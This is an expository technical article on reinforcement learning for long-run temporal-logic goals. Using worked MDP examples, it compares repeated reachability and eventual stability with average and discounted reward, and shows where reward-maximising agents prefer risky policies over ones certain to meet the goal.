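# Repeated Reachability and Eventual Stability versus Accumulated Reward in Reinforcement Learning

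## Long-run goals and the rewards used to train for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, and the usual measure of success is a sum or average of those numbers. Many tasks are not stated in terms of rewards. Someone may want a patrol robot to keep returning to a gate for as long as it runs, or a controller to swing a pendulum up and eventually keep it upright. Both goals are conditions on the whole infinite future. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, can express such conditions exactly, and reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted it. Their algorithms still need rewards, so someone has to translate the condition into numbers,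 and the obvious translations can train the wrong behaviour.

### A robot on patrol

The usual model of an agent in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and action. Here is a small MDP for a robot that starts in a yard and should look after a gate.

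| Place | Action | Where the robot is next |
|---|---|---|
| yard (start) | bridge | dock with probability 0.9, ditch with 0.1 |
| yard | ford | dock with probability 0.7, ditch with 0.3 |
| dock | charge | dock |
| dock | leave | hall |
| hall | push the door | gate with probability 0.5, still in the hall with 0.5 |
| gate | watch | gate |
| gate | return | dock |
| ditch | wait | ditch, for ever |

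A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its choices can depend on the entire history and can be random; a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Most of what follows uses two memoryless policies. Both take the bridge, leave the dock and push the door. At the gate, the *patrol* policy returns to the dock and starts again, while the *guard* policy stays and watches. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, and an MDP together with a policy determines a probability distribution over runs.

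### Three ways of adding up rewards

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step that ends at the gate and 0 for every other step, and write r₀, r₁, r₂, … for the rewards in order. The discounted reward of a policy is

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value over runs and the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of a reward now, and no policy for the robot can score above 1/(1 − γ) = 10. From the yard, patrol scores about 1.96 and guard about 6.63.

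The average reward is the long-run reward per step,

lim E[ (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t ] as t grows.

One round of the patrol takes four steps on average: one to leave the dock, two pushes at a door that sticks half the time, and one to return. So patrol earns 1/4 per step if the robot gets across the bridge, and 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225 overall. Guard earns 0.9. (The limit need not exist for every policy, so papers have to pick a convention. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take the upper limit, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) takes the lower one. For a memoryless policy in a finite MDP the averages converge, and the two agree.)

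The third measure, the undiscounted total, is E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]. It suits tasks in which rewards eventually stop. Here they do not, so the total is infinite for both patrol and guard. It is infinite whether the robot takes the bridge or the ford, even though the ford triples its chance of ending in the ditch, so the total is not much use for choosing between the two routes.

Another kind of payoff gives a run 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it does not, rather than adding up rewards. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside the total reward. Its expected value is the probability that the policy meets the goal, called the policy's satisfaction probability. This payoff depends on the whole run, and there may be no step at which it could be given.

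### Goals over infinite runs

LTL builds goals by applying temporal operators to facts about the current state, such as "the robot is at the gate". The operator F ("finally") means that something holds now or at some later step, and G ("globally") means that it holds now and at every later step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, restate three classic control exercises this way. Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart is G up, getting an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is F G up.

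For the robot, F gate is a reachability goal, which one visit fulfils. G ¬ditch, "never in the ditch", is a safety goal. The long-run goals come from nesting the operators:

- GF gate, repeated reachability: for every step n there is a step m ≥ n at which the robot is at the gate. In other words, it is there infinitely often.
- FG gate, eventual stability: there is a step n such that the robot is at the gate at every step m ≥ n.

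The two definitions differ in the order of "for every" and "there is", which is easy to skate over and makes all the difference. Any run that meets FG gate also meets GF gate. The converse fails. Take a patrol on which the door happens never to stick:

yard, dock, hall, gate, dock, hall, gate, dock, hall, gate, …

The robot always returns to the gate, so GF gate holds. It also leaves the gate infinitely often, so FG gate does not hold. Negating one kind of goal gives the other kind. A run fails GF gate exactly when it satisfies FG ¬gate, which means that from some step on the robot is never at the gate.

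The goal GF gate sets no limit on the gaps between visits. A robot that stands at the gate at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on meets the goal, although its average reward per step approaches zero. A memoryless policy in a finite MDP cannot space its visits this way, because the expected time between them stays fixed.

No finite part of a run settles whether GF gate or FG gate holds. Whatever the robot has done so far, both goals hold if it is at the gate at every later step, and both fail if it is at the dock at every later step. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, calls a finite beginning good if every continuation meets the goal, bad if none does, and ugly if no amount of further observation could make it good or bad. The first arrival at the gate makes a beginning good for F gate, and the first fall into the ditch makes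 it bad for G ¬ditch. Every beginning is ugly for GF gate and FG gate, so a monitor that reports "true", "false" or "undecided" would always report "undecided".

In this argument, any state can follow any other. An observer with the table above knows that the robot can no longer achieve either goal once it is in the ditch, but a learning agent starts without this knowledge of the environment.

Patrol satisfies GF gate with probability 0.9 and FG gate with probability 0, while guard satisfies both with probability 0.9.

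### Automata that check the goals

Researchers translate such goals into automata to connect them with step-by-step learning. An automaton here is a machine with finitely many states that reads only the relevant facts at each step of a run (at the gate, or not) and changes state as it goes. The goals that these automata can check are called omega-regular objectives, and they include everything that LTL can express.

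An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects its input when the input ends. An infinite run has no end, so acceptance has to depend on what happens infinitely often. A Büchi automaton marks some of its transitions as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For GF gate, one state with two loops is enough. The loop for "at the gate" is accepting, and the loop for "elsewhere" is not.

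A Rabin automaton instead has a list of pairs (B, G), where B and G are sets of transitions (this G is not the operator). The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. FG gate again needs only one state and one pair, with the "elsewhere" loop in B and the "at the gate" loop in G.

FG gate is harder to check with a Büchi automaton, because no deterministic one (a machine with exactly one next state for each input) can do it. If one could, it would have to accept the input "gate, gate, gate, …", so it would take an accepting transition after finitely many steps. If we insert a single "elsewhere" at that point and then return to "gate", the new input still settles at the gate, so the machine must accept it too and eventually take another accepting transition. We can then insert another "elsewhere"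 and repeat the process forever. Because the machine is deterministic, later input cannot change the transitions it took on earlier input. The resulting input therefore produces infinitely many accepting transitions but also leaves the gate infinitely often. The machine accepts a run that never settles, which contradicts the assumption that it can check FG gate.

The argument is an instance of a general correspondence between classes of goals and types of automata. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) explains that deterministic Büchi automata capture the class of goals that includes GF gate. Deterministic co-Büchi automata, which require certain transitions to eventually stop occurring, capture the class that includes FG gate, and deterministic Rabin automata capture all omega-regular objectives.

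Rabin automata are sufficient for all of these goals, and early work on reinforcement learning for them used Rabin automata. However, a Rabin pair requires a run to visit one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often, and it is not obvious what reward should represent the second requirement. A Büchi condition has only the first requirement, so it is more convenient to use. Büchi automata need some nondeterminism to express all of these goals, but surprisingly little.

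A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts. The second part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and is never left once entered. In the automaton for FG gate, the only guess is when to enter the second part. The automaton starts in a state called *searching*, where it can read any input but has no accepting transitions. At any moment it may jump to a state called *committed*. The jump represents a guess that the robot will be at the gate from then on. In *committed*, each further "gate" is an accepting transition, and a single "elsewhere" sends the automaton to a dead state. The automaton accepts an input if at least one way of guessing leads to acceptance. If the robot eventually stays at the gate, a late enough jump leads to acceptance, but if it never settles there, every jump ends in the dead state.

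Limit-deterministic automata are as expressive as Büchi automata with unrestricted guessing (Hahn et al., 2018), and they remain a common choice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) prefers them to Rabin and unrestricted Büchi automata for reinforcement learning. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses a version in which the jump is a separate move that consumes no input.

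Unrestricted guessing can fail when chance is involved. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before it comes. For every sequence, some series of guesses is right throughout, so the automaton accepts it. But if a fair coin chooses the letters, an agent has zero chance of guessing right forever, because it must make each guess knowing only the past.

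### Putting the robot and the automaton together

The product of an MDP and an automaton is a larger MDP that runs both at once. Each of its states pairs a place s with an automaton state q. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability p in the original MDP, then in the product it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading what is observed at s′. A transition in the product is accepting if the automaton's part of it is accepting. If the automaton has nondeterministic choices, they become extra actions for the agent.

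For the robot and FG gate there are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs, most of them irrelevant. A good policy crosses the bridge, walks to the gate with the automaton still in *searching*, jumps to *committed* and then watches forever, with an accepting transition at each step. If the agent jumps while still in the hall, the door sticks half the time, the automaton reads "elsewhere", and the satisfaction probability drops from 0.9 to 0.45. If it jumps in the yard, it has already failed. Waiting does no harm, because no finite delay affects the goal. The agent can therefore put off its guess until it controls the outcome, so a guess that would be hopeless in a coin-tossing environment is harmless here.

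The automaton accepts only runs that meet the goal, so a policy's probability of acceptance in the product never exceeds its probability of meeting the goal, though bad guesses can make it lower. For limit-deterministic automata from the usual constructions, the highest satisfaction probability in the product equals the highest in the original MDP, and a memoryless policy on the product attains it.

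Memoryless on the product is not the same as memoryless in the world. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At the place from which it can either drive to the station or stay put, the right choice depends on whether it has been there already, and the place alone does not reveal that. The automaton's state does, because it distinguishes no visit, one visit and more than one. (Reward machines, which a later section takes up, use the same kind of memory to decide what reward to pay.)

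### Where runs end up

Once a memoryless policy is fixed, only chance determines how a run unfolds. With probability 1, the run ends in a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and where it visits every state again and again. Hahn and colleagues call these sets bottom strongly connected components. Under patrol, the robot ends in the class {dock, hall, gate} with probability 0.9 and in {ditch} with probability 0.1. Under guard, the classes are {gate} and {ditch}, and the robot passes through the dock and the hall only before reaching one of them.

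Both kinds of measure can be calculated from the classes. The probability of GF gate is the probability of ending in a class that contains the gate, and the probability of FG gate is the probability of ending in a class that contains only the gate. The average reward multiplies the probability of ending in each class by the share of steps within it that end at the gate, then adds the results. That share is a quarter in the patrol's class and one in the guard's. The probability of GF gate doesn't depend on the share as long as it is above zero, so a policy that visits the gate often but might fail can have a higher average reward than one that is sure to satisfy GF gate.

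Finding the best policy requires a concept that does not depend on a policy chosen in advance. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions in each, such that none of these actions can lead out of the set and they suffice to get from any state in it to any other. The gate with "watch" is an end component, as is the dock with "charge". The dock, the hall and the gate also form one with the actions "leave", "push" and "return". The hall alone is not an end component, because pushing the door may open it. The yard belongs to none, because there is no way back to it.

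End components matter because, under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the robot takes an action in a state infinitely often, every outcome with positive probability also occurs infinitely often, so these actions never lead outside the set. The run also keeps returning to every state in the set, so those states must be reachable from one another. Whether an automaton accepts a run depends only on what happens infinitely often, and therefore only on this end component.

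For a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. A run can meet the goal only by settling in an accepting end component, so a policy's probability of meeting the goal is at most its probability of reaching one. Once inside, an agent can stay there by choosing at random among the component's actions. With probability 1, it then takes every action and every accepting transition in the component infinitely often, which meets the goal. The highest probability of meeting the goal therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

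*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* states that, almost surely, a run is accepted if and only if it enters an accepting end component and never leaves. This is false if the component may include states or actions that the run stops using. For example, the component of dock, hall and gate is still accepting for GF gate when "charge" is added to its actions, but a robot that charges for ever stays in the component and never reaches the gate again. The statement holds with the proviso that the component consists of exactly the states and actions that recur infinitely often in the run.

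The patrol robot can satisfy GF gate with certainty from the dock, the hall or the gate, but cannot satisfy it from the ditch. The best value in the yard is therefore the larger of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, which is 0.9. FG gate has the same value, computed on the product. In a larger MDP, making the same comparison at every state gives a system of equations, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

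In a finite MDP, some memoryless policy is always optimal for a Büchi condition, but this can fail when there are infinitely many states. Kiefer and colleagues describe an MDP in which the agent, each time it is at its goal state, chooses a number i, then loses for ever with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise returns to the goal. Under a policy with finite memory, the risk on each round does not shrink to zero, so the agent eventually loses with probability 1. A policy that chooses a larger number each time can keep the total risk arbitrarily small, so that the agent returns infinitely often with probability close to 1.

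The method also needs the table, because finding end components requires knowing which transitions are possible, and comparing the bridge with the ford requires knowing the transition probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent knows neither at the start. It can build the product as it goes, and it observes transitions and whatever reward its designer attaches to them. An obvious choice is a reward of 1 for every accepting transition.

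## A sure but rare success against a frequent but risky one

If every accepting transition gives a reward of 1, an agent collects more reward by taking them more often, but a Büchi condition only requires that they keep occurring forever. Hahn and colleagues show how much these two objectives can differ by comparing two policies. The safe policy is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. The risky policy has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step, and otherwise it never takes any. The safe policy is better for the Büchi condition because it always succeeds, while the risky policy succeeds half the time.

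Hahn and colleagues give the comparison in a single sentence, without an MDP, but a small MDP can illustrate it. Ten states form a ring, and the agent starts in one of them. The action *walk* moves it to the next state on the ring, and the step that brings it back to the start is accepting. At the start, the agent can *leap* instead. The leap takes it to a bright state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dark state, and it stays forever in whichever state it reaches. If that is the bright state, every step is accepting, including the leap. If it is the dark state, no step is accepting. The safe policy always walks, and the risky policy leaps immediately.

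### Working out the rewards

The safe policy earns 1 every ten steps, so its average reward is 0.1. The risky policy earns 1 per step in half of its runs and nothing in the other half, so its average reward is 0.5. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore choose the risky policy, which has five times the average reward but half the chance of meeting the goal.

After 1,000 steps, the risky policy has collected either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability, while the safe policy has collected 100. No single run of the risky policy matches its average of 500. The safe policy is ahead in half of all runs, but the risky policy has the higher expected reward because it leads by 900 when it succeeds and trails by only 100 when it fails.

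Discounting gives the same order. On the ring the rewards come at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, and a reward at step n has weight γⁿ⁻¹. The two values are

safe: γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

risky: 0.5 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 they come to about 9.6 and 50.

Perhaps some other discount factor would favour the safe policy? None does. Multiply both values by 1 − γ, which cannot change their order. The risky policy's value becomes 0.5. Since 1 − γ¹⁰ = (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁹), the safe policy's value becomes

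γ⁹ / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹).

The denominator has ten terms, and each is at least γ⁹, so the fraction is at most 1/10. The risky policy is ahead by a factor of at least five at every discount factor.

This depends a little on when the safe policy gets its first reward. Suppose that its rewards come at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on. Its value is then 1/(1 − γ¹⁰), and the same multiplication shows that it beats the risky policy exactly when

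γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ < 1,

which holds for γ below about 0.5005.

| Discount factor | Safe, first reward at step 10 | Safe, first reward at step 1 | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00002 | 1.00001 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.001 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 10.46 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 99.6 | 100.5 | 500 |

Lowering the discount factor is an unreliable way to make the agent prefer the safe policy. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The safe policy wins there because its first reward is certain and the agent almost ignores later ones, even though the goal concerns the infinite future. If the first reward moves from step 1 to step 2, the safe policy's value falls to γ/(1 − γ¹⁰), and it wins only if γ > 1 + γ² + γ³ + … + γ⁹. That is impossible for γ < 1, so the risky policy is again ahead at every discount factor.

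Scaling the reward or adding a constant to it does not change which policy ranks higher. Raising the reward for each accepting transition from 1 to 100 multiplies both policies' values by 100. Adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds b to both averages and b/(1 − γ) to both discounted values. Removing the discount does not help either, because both expected totals are then infinite, as they were for the patrol robot.

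A designer could assign different rewards to different accepting transitions. With 10 for completing the ring and 1 for each step in the bright state, the safe policy averages 1 and the risky policy 0.5, so the safe policy correctly ranks higher. But to choose these rewards, the designer has to know that the ring has ten states. On a ring of 100 states, the same rewards give the safe policy an average of 0.1, so the agent chooses the risky policy. A later section shows that no fixed choice of rewards avoids this problem in every environment.

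### A formula for memoryless policies

The previous section's calculation with recurrent classes works for any memoryless policy on the product of a finite MDP and a Büchi automaton. Let C₁, …, Cₖ be the policy's recurrent classes, and write hᵢ for the probability that a run enters Cᵢ. Write ρᵢ for the rate of accepting transitions in Cᵢ, meaning the long-run share of steps that are accepting once the run is inside. Then

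average reward = h₁ρ₁ + h₂ρ₂ + … + hₖρₖ

satisfaction probability = the sum of hᵢ over the classes with ρᵢ > 0.

Replacing every positive rate by 1 turns the average reward into the satisfaction probability.

To derive the formula for the average, start with a single run. With probability 1 it enters some recurrent class after finitely many steps. What it earned before then is a finite amount, and dividing by an ever larger number of steps makes that amount vanish. Inside the class, the share of time that the run spends in each state s settles at a number μ(s). These numbers add up to 1, and they are the only ones that do so and also satisfy

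μ(s′) = Σ μ(s) P(s, s′) for every state s′ in the class,

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and the sum runs over the states s of the class. The rate ρ is then the sum, over all states s, of μ(s) times the probability that the next step from s is accepting. So the run's average reward up to time t approaches the rate of the class it has entered. These running averages all lie between 0 and 1, which is enough for their expected value to approach the expected value of the limit, and that is the sum above.

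For the patrol robot, μ is 1/4 at the dock, 1/2 in the hall and 1/4 at the gate, which gives the rate of 1/4 found earlier.

The formula for the satisfaction probability follows because a run keeps visiting every state of its recurrent class. If the class has an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often and ρ is positive. Otherwise ρ is 0 and the run fails.

The formula for the average is a standard fact about Markov chains, and fixing a memoryless policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. *Solving generic nonarchimedean semidefinite programs using stochastic game algorithms* (2016) states the formula as a theorem, and *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that it also holds for periodic chains. The ring is periodic, since the safe policy takes an accepting transition with probability 1 at step 10 and probability 0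 at step 11. The chance of a reward at step t therefore never converges, but the running average does.

Under the safe policy, the only recurrent class is the ring, with h = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Under the risky policy, the recurrent classes are the bright state, with h = 0.5 and ρ = 1, and the dark state, with h = 0.5 and ρ = 0.

The formula also accounts for discounted rewards when γ is close to 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward. For the safe policy at γ = 0.99, this product is 0.0955 and the average is 0.1. If two memoryless policies have different average rewards, their discounted rewards rank them in the same order whenever γ is close enough to 1. At lower discount factors, the ranking also depends on when rewards arrive and on any rewards the agent collects on the way to failure, which a later section discusses.

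### When the rankings agree

If S is a policy's satisfaction probability and r is the mean rate of accepting transitions over its successful runs, the formula gives an average reward of S × r. A tenfold rise in r therefore makes up for a tenfold fall in S. This exchange is the source of the whole problem, because under the goal a higher r cannot make up for a lower S.

Take a reliable policy with S₁ and r₁ and a less reliable one with S₂ < S₁ and r₂. The average reward puts the less reliable policy ahead exactly when

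r₂ / r₁ > S₁ / S₂.

In the standard example r₂/r₁ is 10 and S₁ is 1, so the risky policy has the higher average reward once its chance of success exceeds 10%. At 11% it averages 0.11 against the safe policy's 0.1, and an agent that maximises average reward will give up certain success for an 89% chance of permanent failure. On a ring of n states the threshold is 1/n, so for any nonzero chance of success, the risky policy has the higher average reward if the ring is long enough.

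Average reward can rank two policies in the wrong order without doing harm, because the agent only needs the best policy to come first. The patrol robot from the previous section could cross by the ford and then stay at the gate, which satisfies GF gate with probability 0.7 and has an average reward of 0.7. If it takes the bridge and then patrols, the satisfaction probability is 0.9 but the average reward is 0.225, so average reward ranks this pair in the wrong order. But the robot can also take the bridge and then stay at the gate, which gives 0.9 on both measures, and both rank that policy first. The standard example is harmful because the agent cannot combine the safe route with the high frequency of visits.

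This suggests that maximising the average is safe when every accepting end component the agent can reach allows the same best rate r. No policy can then average more than r times the highest satisfaction probability, and only a policy that attains that probability can reach this bound. The automaton for FG gate in the previous section already meets this condition with r = 1, because every step of a successful run is accepting once the automaton has committed.

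Failure must also be permanent for the two rankings to disagree about which policy is best. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other state. The best possible average, g, is then the same from every state, because the agent can move to a better state first and the steps it takes to get there don't affect the long-run average. If g is positive, a memoryless policy that achieves it can only end up in recurrent classes with rate g, since a class with a lower rate would pull its average below g. All of those classes contain accepting transitions, so the policy meets the goal with probability 1. If the dark state had an exit back to the ring, an agent that maximises average reward might still leap, but if it landed in the dark state it would return to the ring and try again.

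Maximizing average reward can lower the satisfaction probability only by a limited amount. No rate exceeds 1, so a policy's satisfaction probability is never lower than its average reward. A policy that averages 0.95, for example, meets the goal with probability at least 0.95. Let S* be the highest satisfaction probability and r* the rate of a policy that attains it. The policy with the best average must average at least S* × r*, so its satisfaction probability is at least that high. This guarantees only 0.1 in the standard example, but if success comes at nearly every step, r* is close to 1 and the guarantee is close to S*.

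### Published versions of the example

Hahn and colleagues also give a worked version, Example 2, set in a grid world with four cells. The goal is (G ¬blue) ∧ (GF green), which means never being on a blue cell and being on green cells infinitely often. Cell 1 is blue, and Cells 2 and 3 are green. The agent starts in Cell 0, which has no colour. With action *a*, it can move back and forth between Cell 0 and Cell 3 forever, which meets the goal with certainty and earns a reward every second step. Action *b* leads with probability p to Cell 2, where the agent can stay and earn a reward at every step, and with probability 1 − p to Cell 1, where a single visit permanently violates the safety part of the goal.

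The formula gives an average of 1/2 for the safe route and p for the risky one, so an agent that maximises average reward chooses *b* when p > 1/2. This agrees with the threshold that Hahn and colleagues state. (The caption in the 2018 preprint by Hahn and colleagues sends the failed branch to Cell 3. That cell is green, so action *b* would carry no risk at all. The version published in 2019 has Cell 1.)

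Example 2 is a counterexample to a claim about a reward scheme that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014. The scheme is based on Rabin automata and gives a positive reward for transitions in G and a negative one for those in B. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy meets the goal with probability 1, then for some Rabin pair every reward-maximising policy does so too, provided that the discount factor is high enough and the penalty is large enough compared with the reward. Example 2 needs only one pair, with an empty B, so no transition is penalised. Making the penalty larger therefore has no effect, and the scheme amounts to a fixed reward for each accepting transition. According to Hahn and colleagues, the same fault affects later methods that replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The documentation of Mungojerrie, a software tool for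 learning omega-regular objectives, lists the 2014 scheme with a warning that it may produce incorrect results and refers readers to these examples.

The example isn't hard to learn, so whether learning succeeds depends on the choice of reward. Its product has eight states, and Hahn and colleagues included it among their test problems under the name riskReward. They used a different reward scheme, described in a later section, with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth in each state. It found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in about a second and a half.

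Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, strip the problem down to two actions. Action A leads to a cycle in which the agent is in an accepting state at every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state in which the agent then stays, and otherwise to a sink. The discounted values are

A: 1 / (1 − γ²)

B: α / (1 − γ).

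Both values leave out the step it takes to get there, which would multiply them by γ. Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), action B has the higher value exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ). The grid world of Hahn and colleagues has the same structure, so the same threshold applies to p there.

A reward-maximising agent chooses B only when α is above 1/(1 + γ), a threshold that approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The caption to this example gives the range as 1/2 to 1 for every discount factor, which is too wide. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, for example, A is worth 1.33 and B is worth 1.2, so the agent chooses A. The main point of Voloshin and colleagues still holds, because the threshold is below 1 for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so some value of α makes the agent choose B even though A is certain to succeed.

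They call the agent's mistake "catastrophic myopic behavior", which is an odd name because myopia would mean giving too little weight to later rewards, and here a lower discount factor makes the agent more cautious. At γ = 0.1 the agent takes the risk only if α is above 0.91, while at γ = 0.9 it does so whenever α is above 0.53. A higher discount factor gives more weight to the extra later rewards that B brings, so the agent is more willing to take the risk.

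Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, a method for training one policy to follow many different LTL instructions, adapt the same MDP and set α to 0.99. The risky action now fails only once in a hundred attempts, and at high discount factors it is worth nearly twice as much as the safe one. At γ = 0.99, for example, the values are 99 and about 50.3. They report that the risky action has the higher value for all γ between 0.01 and 1, which is correct up to rounding, since the exact threshold is 1/0.99 − 1 = 1/99, or about 0.0101. Almost any discount factor in practical use therefore leads to the wrong choice in this version, although the mistake lowers the satisfaction probability by only one percentage point. Jackermeier and Abate still discount every step in their own training, because they want policies that make progress quickly and will accept a slightly lower chance of success.

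*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the most lifelike version, in which an office robot patrols four corner rooms, A, B, C and D, and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire dangles across the corridor between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, but the attempt disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the repair works, the robot can use the short route from then on.

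Which policy earns more depends on the lengths of the corridors. Suppose all four are equally long. A round on the short route then takes four corridors, and a round on the safe route takes six, three from A to B and three back. If we ignore repair time, the average reward per corridor is 0.8/4 = 0.2 for the risky policy and 1/6, or about 0.17, for the safe one. The risky policy earns more as long as the repair succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

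The risky policy would still be worth more with discounting. Let x be the discount over the length of two corridors, so that 0 < x < 1. With a reward at the end of each round, the risky policy is worth 0.8x²/(1 − x²) and the safe policy x³/(1 − x³). Cancelling common factors shows that the risky policy is worth more when 0.8 > 0.2x + 0.2x², which always holds because the right-hand side is below 0.4. The safe policy could be worth more if the corridor between A and B were much longer, because the detour would then lengthen the round by a smaller proportion.

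Hahn and colleagues trace the problem to the difference between maximising expected reward and maximising the probability that the reward is positive. That explanation fits the office, where the danger lies on the first leg of the first round and a robot that fails has earned nothing. In general, though, what matters is the probability that the rewards never stop, since a robot could complete three rounds, break down and still have a positive total.

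### Success at a vanishing rate

In all of these examples the safe policy has a positive average reward, just a smaller one than its rival. A policy whose successes grow ever rarer, like the robot in the previous section that stands at the gate at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, has an average reward of zero. To see how the average ranks such a policy, take an MDP with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, and let the goal be to choose *b* infinitely often, with a reward of 1 each time. One policy chooses *b* at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and *a* at all other steps. There is always another power of two to come, so it meets the goal in every run. After t steps it has chosen *b* at most 1 + log₂ t times, so its average reward so far is at most

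(1 + log₂ t) / t,

which tends to zero. It collects 10 rewards in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million.

Always choosing *a* also has an average reward of zero, and it fails in every run. The policy that is certain to succeed therefore has the same average reward as one that is certain to fail. It has a lower average reward than a policy that tosses a coin at the start, then chooses *b* once every million steps if the coin lands heads and never chooses *b* if it lands tails.

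The formula for memoryless policies does not apply here because the agent has to count steps without any upper limit. With a fixed amount of memory, the policy and the MDP together form a finite Markov chain, and every successful recurrent class has a positive rate. A discounted reward does distinguish the two policies. At γ = 0.99, the powers-of-two policy has a discounted reward of about 6.4, while always choosing *a* has 0. However, always choosing *b* has a discounted reward of 100, even though it meets the goal exactly as well as the powers-of-two policy.

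## Eventual stability and why penalties do not always help

Under repeated reachability, failed runs average zero reward per step, while successful runs can have very different averages. Eventual stability reverses this. If the agent earns 1 for every step that ends in a good state, every successful run averages exactly 1 because it contains only finitely many bad steps. Failed runs can have different averages, since one may be bad at every step and another only once in a thousand steps.

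Suppose a ring has twenty states, all good except the start, and the goal is FG good. The action *circle* moves the agent round the ring, so 19 of every 20 steps earn a reward. At the start the agent can instead *settle*, which moves it permanently to a good state with probability 0.9 or a bad state with probability 0.1. An agent that maximises average reward will circle, because circling averages 0.95 and settling averages 0.9. But the circling policy never meets the goal, since it keeps returning to the start, while the settling policy meets it with probability 0.9, the highest any policy can achieve.

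For a memoryless policy with satisfaction probability S, the recurrent-class formula now gives

average reward = S + (1 − S) × f,

where f is the mean share of good steps on failed runs. The circling policy has S = 0 and f = 0.95. The settling policy has S = 0.9 and f = 0, because its failures are bad throughout.

An obvious remedy is to charge the agent a penalty R for each bad step. The averages become

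circling: 0.95 − 0.05R

settling: 0.9 − 0.1R,

and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.05 × (1 + R). At R = 10, circling averages 0.45 and settling −0.1. The penalty hurts the better policy more, since 10% of its steps are bad on average, against 5% for circling. No other value of R would help. Every step here is either good or bad, so a policy with a share g of good steps averages g − R(1 − g) = (1 + R)g − R. The penalty only rescales the old reward and subtracts a constant, which cannot change the order.

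Discounting does not help either. The circling policy's bad steps are steps 20, 40, 60 and so on, and their share of the total discounted weight is γ¹⁹ / (1 + γ + … + γ¹⁹), which is at most 1/20. For the settling policy, the expected share of bad steps is 1/10 at every discount factor.

### When certain success is possible

With the simple reward, if some policy meets FG good with probability 1, then every memoryless policy that maximises average reward does too. This guarantee does not hold for repeated reachability. In the standard example, the safe policy was certain to succeed, but the risky one earned a higher average reward.

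A policy that settles with probability 1 averages 1, and no policy can average more, so every reward-maximising policy must also average 1. By the formula above, either S = 1 or f = 1. But a memoryless policy cannot have f = 1, so S = 1. If such a policy fails, it ends in a recurrent class with at least one bad state, and it spends a positive share of its time in each state of that class.

The guarantee weakens as soon as certainty is out of reach. If settling succeeds with probability 0.999, a ring of 10,000 states with one bad state still beats it, at 0.9999. How bad this can get depends on the environment. Consider all deterministic memoryless policies and all their recurrent classes that contain a bad state, and let e be the smallest share of bad steps in any of these classes. A policy with satisfaction probability S then averages at most 1 − (1 − S)e. If S* is the highest satisfaction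 probability, the best average is at least S*, so a deterministic memoryless policy that attains it satisfies

1 − S ≤ (1 − S*) / e.

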